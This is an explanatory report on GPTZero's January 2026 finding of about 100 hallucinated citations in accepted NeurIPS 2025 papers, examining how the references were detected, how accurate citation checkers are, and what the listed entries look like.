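# Hallucinated citations in accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers: the GPTZero report of January 2026

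## What did the report find?

In January 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that dozens of papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading artificial intelligence conference, contained false references that AI had probably written. It had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and it published a table of 100 hallucinated citations from about 50 of them. A hallucinated citation cites a work that does not exist, or gives a real work invented authors, title or source, in a way typical of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes by predicting text.

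In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list each citation with the title of the paper that contained it and a short comment on what was wrong. The first row comes from "SimWorld", a paper about a simulator for AI agents, which credits an article about web agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith". An article with a matching title exists, but other people wrote it, and the identifier in the reference (a code that should lead to exactly one work) opens a different article. Some of the 100 hallucinated citations therefore refer to real papers but give false authors.

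The business magazine *Fortune* broke the story on 21 January 2026 in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). The article quoted GPTZero's two founders and a statement from the NeurIPS board that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Within days, computer scientists were arguing about what to do with such papers. On 26 January, Jessica (2026) asked in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, whether conferences should retract them or let their authors correct them.

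### NeurIPS and its peer review

NeurIPS, short for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, dates from 1987. For the 39th meeting NeurIPS (2025) counted some 26,400 registrations, against an attendance of 1,354 in 2010. The conference website, NeurIPS (2025), gives the dates as 2 to 7 December 2025 in San Diego, with a second site in Mexico City from 30 November to 5 December. (GPTZero's report puts the meeting in November, which is right only for the first day in Mexico City.)

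In machine learning, the conference paper is usually the publication that counts, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk is a step toward a journal article. Goldman noted that hiring and tenure often depend on a researcher's peer-reviewed papers. Large AI labs also recruit at NeurIPS, where a strong showing can lead directly to a job offer.

The organisers choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers read and judge each submission. At least three reviewers evaluated each paper, according to Shmatko and colleagues. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) describe the procedure. Reviewers had from 29 May to 2 July to review papers without knowing who wrote them. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) overall. Authors could reply in the last week of July, and discussion ran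 until 13 August. An area chair, who oversees the reviews for a group of papers, then recommended a decision, and authors were due to hear the result on 18 September.

*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the NeurIPS main track had 20,518 reviewers and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52 percent. These figures exclude two smaller tracks, one for datasets and benchmarks and one for position papers, which had their own chairs and selection. Five years earlier, the conference received 9,467 submissions. Shmatko and colleagues described the growth since then as an increase of more than 220 percent, but the two totals give an increase of 128 percent.

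### References and hallucinations

A paper's references let readers check its claims about earlier work and find the experiments behind results they want to build on. They also show that the authors know the work in their field. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that citations matter especially in AI, where results are notoriously hard to reproduce, because they let other researchers trace a result to something they can test. A hallucinated citation leads them to a source that does not exist or to the wrong paper.

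In research on LLMs, "hallucination" means output that is fluent and confident but false. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, a study of the same 100 citations, compares an LLM to a very advanced version of a phone's autocomplete. The model continues a text with words that tend to follow one another in the material it learned from, and sometimes the word that fits best is a made-up name or date. References are especially prone to this because ordinary prose can be roughly right, but a reference must give the exact names, title, journal or conference, year and identifier. An LLM that has learned from millions of papers can produce all of these in the right order and format, with a plausible title and a well-known conference, even if no such publication exists.

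### GPTZero

Tian built the first version of GPTZero at Princeton over the winter break of his final year, in the weeks after ChatGPT became popular. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet* that the site crashed within a week as 30,000 people came to try it. Tian runs the business with Alex Cui, its chief technology officer and a friend from high school in Toronto. By October 2026, GPTZero had more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, and Superhuman (formerly Grammarly) had agreed to buy it.

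GPTZero's best-known product estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. For the NeurIPS papers, the company used a newer tool, Hallucination Check, which searches the web and academic databases for each reference and flags those it cannot match. NeurIPS was the second AI conference GPTZero had checked. In December 2025, it reported 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which is about as prestigious as NeurIPS.

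Shmatko and colleagues said they wanted to expose a weakness in peer review, not to criticise the particular organisers, area chairs and reviewers of NeurIPS 2025. They wrote that generative AI, paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale) and the pressure to publish had driven up submissions until reviewers were "outnumbered and outgunned". GPTZero also had a commercial interest. The report closes by recommending the company's Hallucination Check to authors, reviewers and editors, and Tian told Goldman that ICLR had hired GPTZero to check future submissions. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* also pointed out the promotional side. That is a reason to look closely at how the company counts, which readers can do because the table prints the references in question and anyone can search for them.

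Tian considered the NeurIPS result more serious than the ICLR one because these papers had already been accepted and presented. He told Goldman that nobody had documented such citations before in the published proceedings of "the top machine learning conference". His claim concerns only what had been documented at NeurIPS, and GPTZero's report is limited to papers from 2025, so it cannot show when such references first appeared there. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study also from January, covers about 300 papers with hallucinated references from conferences in the neighbouring field of computational linguistics, including some from a 2025 meeting.

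### How many citations, in how many papers?

Coverage of the report often mixed up its figures. Shmatko and colleagues wrote that the scan had found hundreds of hallucinated citations, but they listed only 100, from about 50 papers, and wrote that a human expert had verified every one. Goldman's article reported hundreds of citations in at least 53 papers, which combines the larger citation count with the paper count for the smaller one. The published evidence supports 100 citations in roughly that many papers. Read literally, the line under the report's own headline means that at least 100 papers, rather than 100 citations, have confirmed hallucinations.

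The rest of the hundreds of hallucinated citations may be further entries in the same bibliographies, or they may belong to papers that the table leaves out. The citation column is headed "Example of Verified Hallucination", which suggests that the table is a selection. If so, the share of affected papers in GPTZero's scan could be higher than the table shows.

The report gives two figures for the number of papers. The introduction describes the 100 citations as "spanning over 51 NeurIPS papers", but the table's heading gives 53. In June 2026, the table's 100 rows covered 51 different titles. The Decoder used 51, while Goldman and Jessica used 53. Ansari noticed the discrepancy and used the heading's figure of 53.

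GPTZero's page does not explain the difference. The company may have edited the table after publishing it. It changed the page at least once, to add a note that one listed paper's authors had supplied the reference they meant to give. The Decoder also reported 15 hallucinated citations in a single paper, where the June table has 13. But Ansari's study, dated 6 February 2026, already gave 13 as the highest number for any paper, so any such edit must have been made in the first two weeks or so after the story broke. A miscount would explain the figures just as well. Based on the table itself, 51 is the better number.

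For the overall rate the choice makes almost no difference:

| Papers affected | Share of the 4,841 papers scanned | Share of all 5,290 papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.05% | 0.96% |
| 53 | 1.09% | 1.00% |

Both counts round to 1.1 percent of the papers scanned, the figure the NeurIPS board used in its reply. Ansari divided by all accepted papers instead and got about 1 percent. The scanned papers are the better base because GPTZero did not examine the other 449, about 8.5 percent of the total. The report gives no reason for leaving them out. If hallucinated citations were as common in those 449 papers as in the rest, they would add about five papers to the list. Later audits, using other tools and definitions, found higher counts.

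Each of these percentages is the share of papers with at least one hallucinated citation on the list. The report does not give the number of references that the software checked, so readers cannot calculate what share of all references was false.

The 100 listed citations are spread unevenly across the 51 papers. Twenty-two papers have one each and 25 have two. The other four have 4, 5, 6 and 13, or 28 in total. The paper with 13, on measuring uncertainty in language models, adds substantially to the citation count but barely changes the share of papers affected.

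GPTZero also ran its AI-text detector on the papers. Tian told Goldman that around half of those with hallucinated citations were likely to be AI-generated or to have involved heavy AI use. The share in the table is slightly lower, with 20 of the 51 titles marked as a likely mix of human and AI text and two marked as likely AI-generated. The paper with 13 hallucinated citations has neither mark. Such detectors have often been criticized for labelling human writing as AI-written, so these marks are weaker evidence than the citations, which a reader can look up.

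## How were the citations found, and how far can such checks be trusted?

To compile its list, GPTZero used its Hallucination Check software to flag references, which staff then examined. Cui, GPTZero's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the software looks up each reference's authors, title, place of publication and link. It flags a reference if it finds no such work or if the details only partly match a real one. Partial matches count because an LLM may start from a real paper and alter it. Cui mentioned citations of real papers with about five nonexistent authors added, which no human would reasonably do by mistake.

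The software searches databases including Google Scholar, PubMed (for medicine), Crossref (a registry of published articles) and arXiv (a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review). According to Ansari, it also checks links and DOIs, a common kind of identifier.

Before searching, the software has to split the bibliography into individual references, a common source of error. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, note that GPTZero's checker accepts only PDF files. A PDF records how a page looks, so a program has to work out where each entry begins and which words are the title. Entries may run across a column or page break. In tests by Li and colleagues, rule-based software read the authors correctly in 85.6 percent of cases, and having an LLM reread the text raised this to 98.2 percent.

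When a checker misreads a real reference, the reference looks false. Li and colleagues tested an open-source checker, Hallucinator, on the same kind of references in two formats. It wrongly flagged 99 of 579 real references read from PDFs (17 percent), but only 31 of 1,023 read from BibTeX files (3 percent). BibTeX, a format many researchers use to store references, keeps the authors, title and year in separate labelled fields.

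A search can also fail because a real work is not online. Shmatko and colleagues give archival documents and unpublished works as examples, and advise users to have a person check each flagged citation.

### What counts as a hallucinated citation

Shmatko and colleagues call the use of LLMs to produce false references "vibe citing", by analogy with "vibe coding", or writing software with AI. They list three kinds of error that they consider common in LLM output and rare in human writing:

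- The reference combines or paraphrases the titles, authors or locators (such as page numbers) of one or more real sources.
- The authors, title, link, DOI, or the journal, conference or publisher are invented.
- The reference alters the authors or title of a real source, for example by guessing a first name from an initial, adding or dropping authors, or paraphrasing the title.

They exclude obvious spelling mistakes, dead links, missing locators and other errors that a person could plausibly make. A reference with only such errors is a flawed citation. Their example is a well-known article on deep learning:

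| Type | Reference |
|---|---|
| Real | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, "Deep learning", *Nature* 521, pp. 436–444, 2015 |
| Flawed | Y. LeCun, Y. Bengio and Geoff Hinton, "Deep leaning", *Nature* 521(7553), pp. 436–444, 2015 |
| Hallucinated | Samuel LeCun Jackson, "Deep learning", *Science & Nature*, pp. 23–45, 2021 |

The flawed version has a misspelled title and a shortened first name, but a reader would still find the article. The hallucinated version has the right title and one right surname, but everything else is wrong, including the journal name.

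Their other example is less clear-cut. It starts from a technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, a language model for mathematics, and the flawed version leaves out one author. But the list of LLM errors also includes dropped authors, so this mistake could put a reference in either class. The hallucinated version is easier to recognise because its arXiv number begins with 2909. These numbers start with the year and month, so the paper would date from September 2029.

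### The accuracy claims

According to Goldman, GPTZero says its tool is more than 99 percent accurate. Shmatko and colleagues instead write that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false positives (real references wrongly flagged), because it flags anything it cannot verify online.

Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, on both real and hallucinated references. Since nearly every reference in a typical bibliography is real, accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the tool is right about the real ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 references are hallucinated. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8 percent accurate but would find none of them. A program that caught 99 percent of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real ones would be 95 percent accurate, and it would raise about 500 false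 alarms to find about 20 hallucinated references.

GPTZero's two claims cannot both be true of the same references. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of bad references the tool catches and the share of real ones it passes. If, as Shmatko and colleagues say, it catches 99 percent of the bad ones and does worse on the real ones, its accuracy must be below 99 percent. Goldman's article probably uses "accurate" to mean the catch rate. Shmatko and colleagues do not describe the test behind their figure. They also apply the figure to "flawed" citations, which they define as ordinary human errors, though they presumably mean bad references of every kind.

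Both figures come from the company that sells the tool, which raised $10 million from investors in 2024. In its NeurIPS report, the company calls Hallucination Check "the only tool of its kind", but Li and colleagues name four other commercial checkers, including Citely and SwanRef, as well as free ones.

### Tests by outsiders

At least two academic teams have tested GPTZero's checker on references they already knew to be real or fabricated, and both found that it caught much less than 99 percent of the fabricated ones.

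For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled two sets of references. The first came from research papers and public records of papers, including some on arXiv and on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review. At least two of the researchers examined each reference, and they left out any they could not agree on, which left 2,889 real references and 467 fake ones. For the second set, they collected clean entries from public databases, kept 3,586 unchanged, and made 2,500 fakes by planting errors in the title, the authors, or details such as the year and DOI.

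GPTZero caught 72 percent of the fakes in each set, but it also wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean database entries and 47 percent of the real references in the other set. References in actual papers are often incomplete or oddly formatted, and the tool had to check references like these at NeurIPS. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, wrongly flagged none of the clean entries but 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in the other set.

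Li and colleagues built their test from the reference lists of 50 recent papers in machine learning and computer science. They made the false references by using an LLM to change one detail in each, and they formatted the references in five common bibliography styles. About two-thirds of the real references had harmless changes, such as initials in place of first names. GPTZero flagged 67 percent of the false references and 37 percent of the real ones.

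Its most common false alarm was about the year, which it flagged as wrong in about a third of the references where the year was not the planted error. Many papers appear on arXiv a year or more before a conference or journal publishes them, which may explain some of these flags. A wrong year alone does not meet any of GPTZero's three criteria, so a person could dismiss such flags quickly.

These results call for some caution, partly because each team offers its own checker, and that checker did best in the team's own test. The checker from Shi and colleagues caught 444 of the 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 real references. These numbers have changed since The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported that the checker caught all 467 fakes and wrongly rejected 100 real references. GPTZero's count of 1,358 false positives is the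 same in both accounts.

Both teams also treated every flag as final, which GPTZero tells its users not to do. Shi and colleagues used a broad definition of a fake that includes real works cited with the wrong conference or journal, some of which GPTZero might call flawed rather than fake. This difference could explain part of the low catch rate, but not the flags on real references.

Planted errors may also be harder to find than those an LLM makes unprompted. Li and colleagues ran their own checker on 807 false references that had led the organisers of the 2026 ICLR conference to reject papers. It labelled 796 of them hallucinated and found an average of 2.24 different errors in each of those. A checker has more chances to catch a reference with several wrong details than one with a single altered word. But GPTZero's catch rate was no better on the fakes that Shi and colleagues had found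 in real papers, so this difference probably does not explain most of its misses.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five open tools on 104 references from three documents. They had first checked the references by hand and found that 71 were real and 33 were hallucinated or otherwise faulty. None of the tools was their own, and GPTZero was not included. RefChecker found the most faulty references but also flagged about half of the real ones. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, used RefChecker for a later audit of NeurIPS. The audit defined hallucinated citations narrowly and used a web search for references it could not match at first.

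| Test | Checker | Bad references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, database entries | GPTZero | 1,809 of 2,500 (72%) | 623 of 3,586 (17%) |
| Shi and colleagues, real papers | GPTZero | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| Li and colleagues | GPTZero | 757 of 1,122 (67%) | 372 of 1,001 (37%) |
| Badalova and Mayr | RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
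| Badalova and Mayr | CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Badalova and Mayr | Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Badalova and Mayr | HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| Badalova and Mayr | HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

The test used only three documents, so the ranking of the five tools could easily change in a larger one. HalRef may have been at a particular disadvantage, since its designer made it for papers formatted for one group of conferences. But every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references, and the one with the fewest false positives also missed the most faulty references.

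Li and colleagues blame part of the problem on tools that label every reference either real or fake. Their checker has a third category for cases that a search cannot settle, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", a blog post, or page numbers that no database records. They recommend that a person verify every flag before an editor or conference acts on it, and Badalova and Mayr give much the same advice.

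### How many false alarms would a scan of NeurIPS produce?

Even a very low false positive rate produces many false alarms in a scan of this size. Other audits indicate roughly how many references the 4,841 papers contain. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes an audit called GhostCite that covered 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from leading AI, machine learning and security venues, an average of 39 per paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from many fields, or about 44 per paper. The table below also includes a round figure of 50.

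| References per paper | Total in 4,841 papers | False alarms at 0.5% | False alarms at 5% | False alarms at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 189,000 | 940 | 9,400 | 70,000 |
| 44 | 213,000 | 1,070 | 10,700 | 79,000 |
| 50 | 242,000 | 1,210 | 12,100 | 90,000 |

(The calculation treats all of the references as real, which makes little difference because so few are not.)

At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent and 39 references per paper, the software would wrongly flag about 940 references. If the papers contained 300 hallucinated citations and the software caught nearly all of them, only about one flag in four would be right. The accuracy of the list therefore depends heavily on the people who reviewed the flags.

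It is uncertain how thoroughly GPTZero's staff checked the flagged citations. Goldman wrote that a member of the company's machine-learning team verified every one. Shmatko and colleagues claim only that a human expert verified the ones they present. At the 37 percent rate that Li and colleagues measured, the staff would have had at least 70,000 flags to check, which would have taken more than 1,100 hours at one minute each. Yet the NeurIPS report came only weeks after the one on ICLR. Either the software flagged a far smaller share of references at NeurIPS than in the outside tests, or the staff had a quick way to discard most of the flags, for instance those that concerned only the year.

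### When the detector is at fault

Citation counts that rely on automatic matching can be badly wrong. In an audit of 50 survey papers on LLMs, the author first reported that 17.0 percent of the citations led nowhere, and took this "Phantom Rate" as a sign that invented references were endemic. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, rechecked the same papers and found that most of that figure was an artifact of the audit.

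For the new version, İlter took 9,281 references from the papers' LaTeX source files, which avoids the problem of extracting them from PDFs. İlter looked them up in the DOI system, arXiv, Crossref and OpenAlex, an open index of research, and never counted a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. For references with no match or only a partial match, İlter ran another search that compared the authors, then decided each case by hand.

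None of the 939 citations labeled phantoms in the first version turned out to be fabricated. Of the 9,012 references that İlter could check, 13 were fabricated (0.14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent). The rate in the first version was about 120 times as high.

İlter traces the first result to four errors, two of which concern how the program read the papers. It often copied extra text after a DOI, which made lookups of valid DOIs fail, so it reported real works as missing. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. None of the 939 phantoms was a fabricated reference, so the first version missed all 13. The other two errors were per-paper statistics that İlter could not reproduce and a study period given as 16 months instead of four and a half.

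İlter's correction is a reason to give less weight to the "100s" of hallucinated citations that GPTZero mentions but does not list. It does not suggest that the 100 listed entries are false alarms, because GPTZero's staff examined those and published the details. The larger number is still plausible, since at İlter's rate of 0.14 percent, 189,000 references would include about 270 fabricated ones. This comparison is rough, because arXiv surveys are a different kind of paper and 11 of İlter's 13 cases came from two of them.

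### What a human check can settle

A person can often establish that a reference is wrong as printed by looking up the journal pages it gives, if they have access, or by checking whether its arXiv number leads to the stated paper. Most of GPTZero's comments in the table concern errors that can be checked in these ways. For example, one finance paper cites volume 14 of a journal that, according to GPTZero, has no volume 14.

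It is harder to show that no such work exists anywhere. An entry in "Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification" gives four authors, a title and the words "preprint, 2024", but no arXiv number or link. GPTZero says the authors match those of another paper but the title does not. An LLM could have made up the title, or it could be the working title of a manuscript that nobody had put online. A web search would give the same result in both cases. GPTZero itself says that its tool wrongly flags some unpublished works.

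"AutoSciDACT", a paper about automated scientific discovery, cited a preprint about "Mineclip", a supposed method for annotating videos. GPTZero listed the reference in its report. It had found no matching title or authors, and the arXiv number led to an unrelated article. The paper's authors replied that a mistake had occurred "in the generation of that reference" and supplied the one they had meant to cite, "Mine your own view", a 2021 preprint with the same first author but a different title, year and arXiv number. GPTZero added their correction below the table and left the entry in place.

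GPTZero was right that the printed reference was false, and a reader could not have used it to find the source. But a real source existed, and GPTZero's comment had not identified it. Ansari, working from the company's notes, cited the same entry as an example of total fabrication, a category for references that overlap with no real work. Some other entries in that category may also have real sources, which only the papers' authors could identify.

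Looking up a reference also cannot show that an LLM produced it. Shmatko and colleagues infer this from the type of error, and they define a vibe citation as one that "likely resulted" from generative AI. The inference is strong when a real paper is cited with a list of nonexistent authors. It is weaker for an entry in "MaterialRefGS", a paper on 3D graphics, which cites a work called "Physically-based rendering" and lists its author as "Why Physically-Based Rendering". The journal, issue, year and pages match a real article. An LLM might have garbled the rest, but a program that misread the article's title page could have made the same errors.

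Errors like that can come from the databases that researchers rely on. In *A hallucinated NeurIPS citation propagated into OpenReview and Google Scholar*, Roth (2026) pointed out a reference to a paper supposedly published at NeurIPS 2026. This was in May 2026, before the conference had decided which papers to accept. The same false claim appeared in the BibTeX entries that OpenReview and Google Scholar offer for download. An author who copied either entry would have a false reference without having used an LLM. In Information Matters, researchers who found untraceable references in 69 of more than 3,200 papers, mostly about AI in education, wrote that such a reference does not by itself show AI use, because incomplete information, unusual publications or simple mistakes could also explain it.

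One way to estimate the effect of LLMs is to compare papers from before and after they came into wide use. According to Badalova and Mayr, Zhao and colleagues did this by counting only the rise in unmatched references above the earlier level. Shmatko and colleagues give no baseline for NeurIPS. Such a baseline would help show how many of these errors appeared in papers before ChatGPT, but it could not establish the cause of any single error.

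### Has anyone rechecked the list?

Ansari sorted all 100 entries into types by hand, comparing each citation with GPTZero's comment on it. Any mistake in the comments could carry over into the results, so this is not an independent check.

Another program was also tested on the list. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker on the website AtomGPT.org that looks up references in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers. It flagged 94 of the 100, mostly because the authors did not match those of any real paper. Each of the six it missed resembled a single real paper in both title and authors. Author names were much less useful in İlter's audit. Nine of the 13 fabricated references there mixed the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of them.

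The 94 flags show that a different program, using a different index, also failed to match most of the entries to real papers. They do not show how reliable that program is, because the test included no genuine references and a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100. *Hallucination Detector* names a test with both genuine and hallucinated references as the most important next step.

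Nobody appears to have published an independent manual check of the whole list. GPTZero has not said how many references its software checked, how many it flagged, or how many of those flags its staff rejected. With these three numbers, outsiders could estimate the tool's false positive rate on the NeurIPS papers.

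## What do the 100 listed citations look like?

Most of the 100 entries look like ordinary references. They have a title, a year and usually a well-known journal or conference, and the errors show only when someone looks the work up. Next to each entry, Shmatko and colleagues noted which details they could match to a real publication. Grouped by those comments, the entries divide as follows:

| What GPTZero could match | Entries |
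|---|---|
| Neither the title nor the authors | 66 |
| The title of a real paper, with other details wrong | 12 |
| Real authors, or most of them, with a title that is not theirs | 10 |
| A partial or unclear match | 12 |

Even in the largest group, with 66 entries, few are invented in every detail. GPTZero found only two with a journal that does not exist, both in the same paper, "Learning the Wrong Lessons". For ten of the 66, the comments point to a real paper that resembles the entry. One entry cites "Freematch", a method for learning from partly labelled data, as a 2021 NeurIPS paper, but a paper with almost the same title appeared at ICLR in 2023. Ten of the 100 entries are cited as NeurIPS papers, and GPTZero could not find any of them there as cited.

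### Examples, field by field

"SimWorld-Robotics", a paper about robots finding their way through simulated cities, has two references that list "Firstname Lastname and Others" as the authors. The first has a title beginning with "Drivlme", the year 2023, and "URL or arXiv ID to be updated" in place of a link. GPTZero found no exact match but suggested a real article from 2024. The second is marked "To appear" with the year 2024, although the article it probably refers to dates from 2020. In both references the name of the system seems to be right, but the other details are missing or wrong.

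Four more entries contain unfilled template text. Three arXiv numbers in "Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling" end in "XXXX", and a reference in "OCTDiff" lists its authors as "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". Two others list only stock names, such as John Smith and Jane Doe, as authors. A reader could see that something was wrong with these eight entries without looking them up. Page numbers can also be a clue, as two entries start on page 1234 and another on page 2345.

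One reference in "Unmasking Puppeteers", a paper on detecting impersonation in video calls, credits John Smith and Jane Doe with an article on "avatar-based interaction in virtual environments". The entry names a real journal and gives a volume, issue, page range, DOI and link. But GPTZero found no such article in the journal, and it describes the DOI and link as fake. The link contains the number from the end of the DOI without its last digit.

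"When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning" cites a real 2023 preprint, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", but lists nine authors who did not write it. Some of the names belong to well-known AI researchers. GPTZero did not flag the title or the arXiv number, and a reader could probably still find the source.

Other entries have real authors and a false title. "Memory-Augmented Potential Field Theory" cites a 2020 paper by nine researchers called "A benchmark model for power system stability controls". The nine did publish a paper together that year, but the title, journal, volume, issue and pages in the reference are wrong. A reference in "Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection" is harder to catch. It credits the economist Claudia Goldin, a leading expert on the gender wage gap, with an article on that subject in a major economics journal. According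 to GPTZero, Goldin has no work with that title, and the volume and pages belong to an unrelated article.

A false reference can also contain a working link. The paper with 13 listed entries cites a method called EFL under the arXiv number 2107.13586, which opens an article with a different title and different authors. Sixteen of the 100 entries give a complete arXiv number, and 13 of those numbers lead to some other paper. A made-up number would usually match a real paper by chance, because the digits after the year and month number that month's submissions in order, and there are many thousands of them.

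Some entries combine several real papers. One in "Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression" takes most of its authors from one paper, its title from a second and its arXiv number from a third. "MTRec" cites "Deepfm", a paper on predicting what people will click, with the authors, year and conference of a different paper. An LLM could have made this mistake, but so could a person who copied an existing BibTeX entry, changed the title and forgot to change the rest.

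The smallest errors are close to what GPTZero would call a flawed citation. "Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts" cites a real paper on testing how well language models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. Readers would find the right paper by searching for its title. GPTZero counts added and dropped authors as signs of an LLM, so this entry has the same status on the list as the article by John Smith and Jane Doe.

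*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references fabricated by different language models, describes some of the same patterns, including real authors with made-up titles and plausible titles that nobody published. This similarity supports GPTZero's view that LLMs produced most of these entries, but it doesn't show where any particular one came from.

### One listed reference is real

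GPTZero could not match a reference listed as "preprint, 2024" in "Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification", but the cited work is real. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* with the same four authors and the full title that the reference gives. According to the article's first page, the journal received it in November 2024 and published it in January 2026, the month of GPTZero's report, so "preprint, 2024" was a fair description when the NeurIPS paper cited it.

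The two papers share two authors, which may explain how one could cite the other before it was easy to find. The NeurIPS paper also compares its own mathematical result with the earlier one in a table. The arXiv version of the NeurIPS paper now gives the cited article's year as 2026.

This entry is a false positive that got past GPTZero's human check. Without it, the list has 99 entries from 50 papers. Those 50 papers are 1.03 percent of the 4,841 scanned, so the overall rate hardly changes. The same mistake is unlikely to affect much of the list, because all but six of the other entries name a journal, a conference or a complete arXiv number that a person can use to look for the work. The six exceptions are the two with placeholder authors, the three with incomplete arXiv numbers, and one that gives just an author, a year and a title.

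### The spread across papers, and the AI-text labels

Almost all of the papers have only one or two entries. The table below also shows which papers GPTZero's AI-text detector labelled as a likely mix of human and AI writing, or as likely AI-generated. It includes the paper whose only listed reference is real, and that paper has no label.

| Listed entries in the paper | Papers | Likely mixed | Likely AI-generated | No label |
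|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| 4, 5, 6 or 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 51 | 20 | 2 | 29 |

These counts are best read as minimums, since GPTZero presents the entries as examples. Only one entry is listed for "ACT as Human", a paper on using language models to label data, but the comment on it mentions "another hallucinated citation in this paper".

A second case is "NFL-BA", a paper about tracking a camera and mapping its surroundings when the light source moves with the camera, as in an endoscope. GPTZero lists two of its references. A third suspect reference appears in both the December 2024 draft and a later version with the final title. Its author list includes "Other authors", and its page numbers are "zz–aa". The entry directly below it is a complete reference to a real paper on nearly the same subject. The suspect reference was probably in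 the NeurIPS file as well, but it is not in GPTZero's table.

GPTZero gave AI-text labels to 43 percent of the papers, and Tian estimated "around half" in Goldman's article. Neither figure shows that papers with hallucinated citations contain more AI-written text than other NeurIPS papers, because GPTZero has not reported how often its detector labelled papers without such citations.

Readers cannot confirm the labels, because there is usually no public record of who or what wrote a paragraph. The labels are also weak evidence about the references. An author who writes a paper unaided may still ask an LLM to format the bibliography, and one who has an LLM polish the prose may enter every reference by hand.

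### Ansari's classification

Ansari sorted the 100 entries into five categories in February 2026. Each entry has a primary category for its most prominent fault and a secondary category for another fault.

| Category | Meaning | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | A mix of real and false details | 27 | 3 |
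| Identifier hijacking | A valid arXiv number, DOI or link that leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfilled template text or an incomplete identifier | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that matches no real work | 1 | 63 |

The first two primary counts give a reasonable picture of the list. They are close to the grouping by GPTZero's comments, which also has 66 entries with no matching title or authors, though not exactly the same 66. But Ansari coded all the entries alone, over three days, so there is no second set of codes to compare. Ansari acknowledges that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be unclear.

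Some of Ansari's codes do not fit the definitions. Ansari coded a reference in "AutoSciDACT" as both a total fabrication, which should have an invented identifier, and identifier hijacking, which requires a valid one. The paper's authors later supplied the real source.

Ansari used the hijacking code for 33 entries, counting primary and secondary codes together, but only 22 of the 100 entries contain a complete arXiv number, DOI or web address. GPTZero found that the DOIs in four of those 22 were fake or did not exist. Ansari must therefore have applied the code more loosely than its definition allows, perhaps by including volume and page numbers that belong to another article.

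Ansari's main finding is that all 100 entries show "compound" failure, meaning more than one kind of fault. But Ansari gave every entry a secondary code, so the result could only be 100 percent. The most common secondary code, for a plausible title, would fit almost any invented reference, since a false reference in a computer vision paper will normally have a title about computer vision. The figure therefore offers little support for Ansari's further claim that the fabrications anticipate how people check references.

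Ansari also concludes that checking a single detail, such as the authors, will not catch these citations. But the checker on AtomGPT.org flagged nearly all of them, mostly because of the authors, and Ansari's own paper says that searching for the exact citation would catch the 66 that are entirely fabricated. Comparing every field would still help with the rest, especially where a real title or a working link makes the reference look valid.

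#### Can the counts show how much authors used AI?

Ansari infers two kinds of author from the number of entries in each paper. He attributes the 92 percent of papers with one or two entries to light use of AI, for polishing or filling gaps, and the other 8 percent to heavy reliance on it. The table has a single peak, at one or two entries, with four papers scattered above it, although Ansari describes the distribution as bimodal, or two-peaked.

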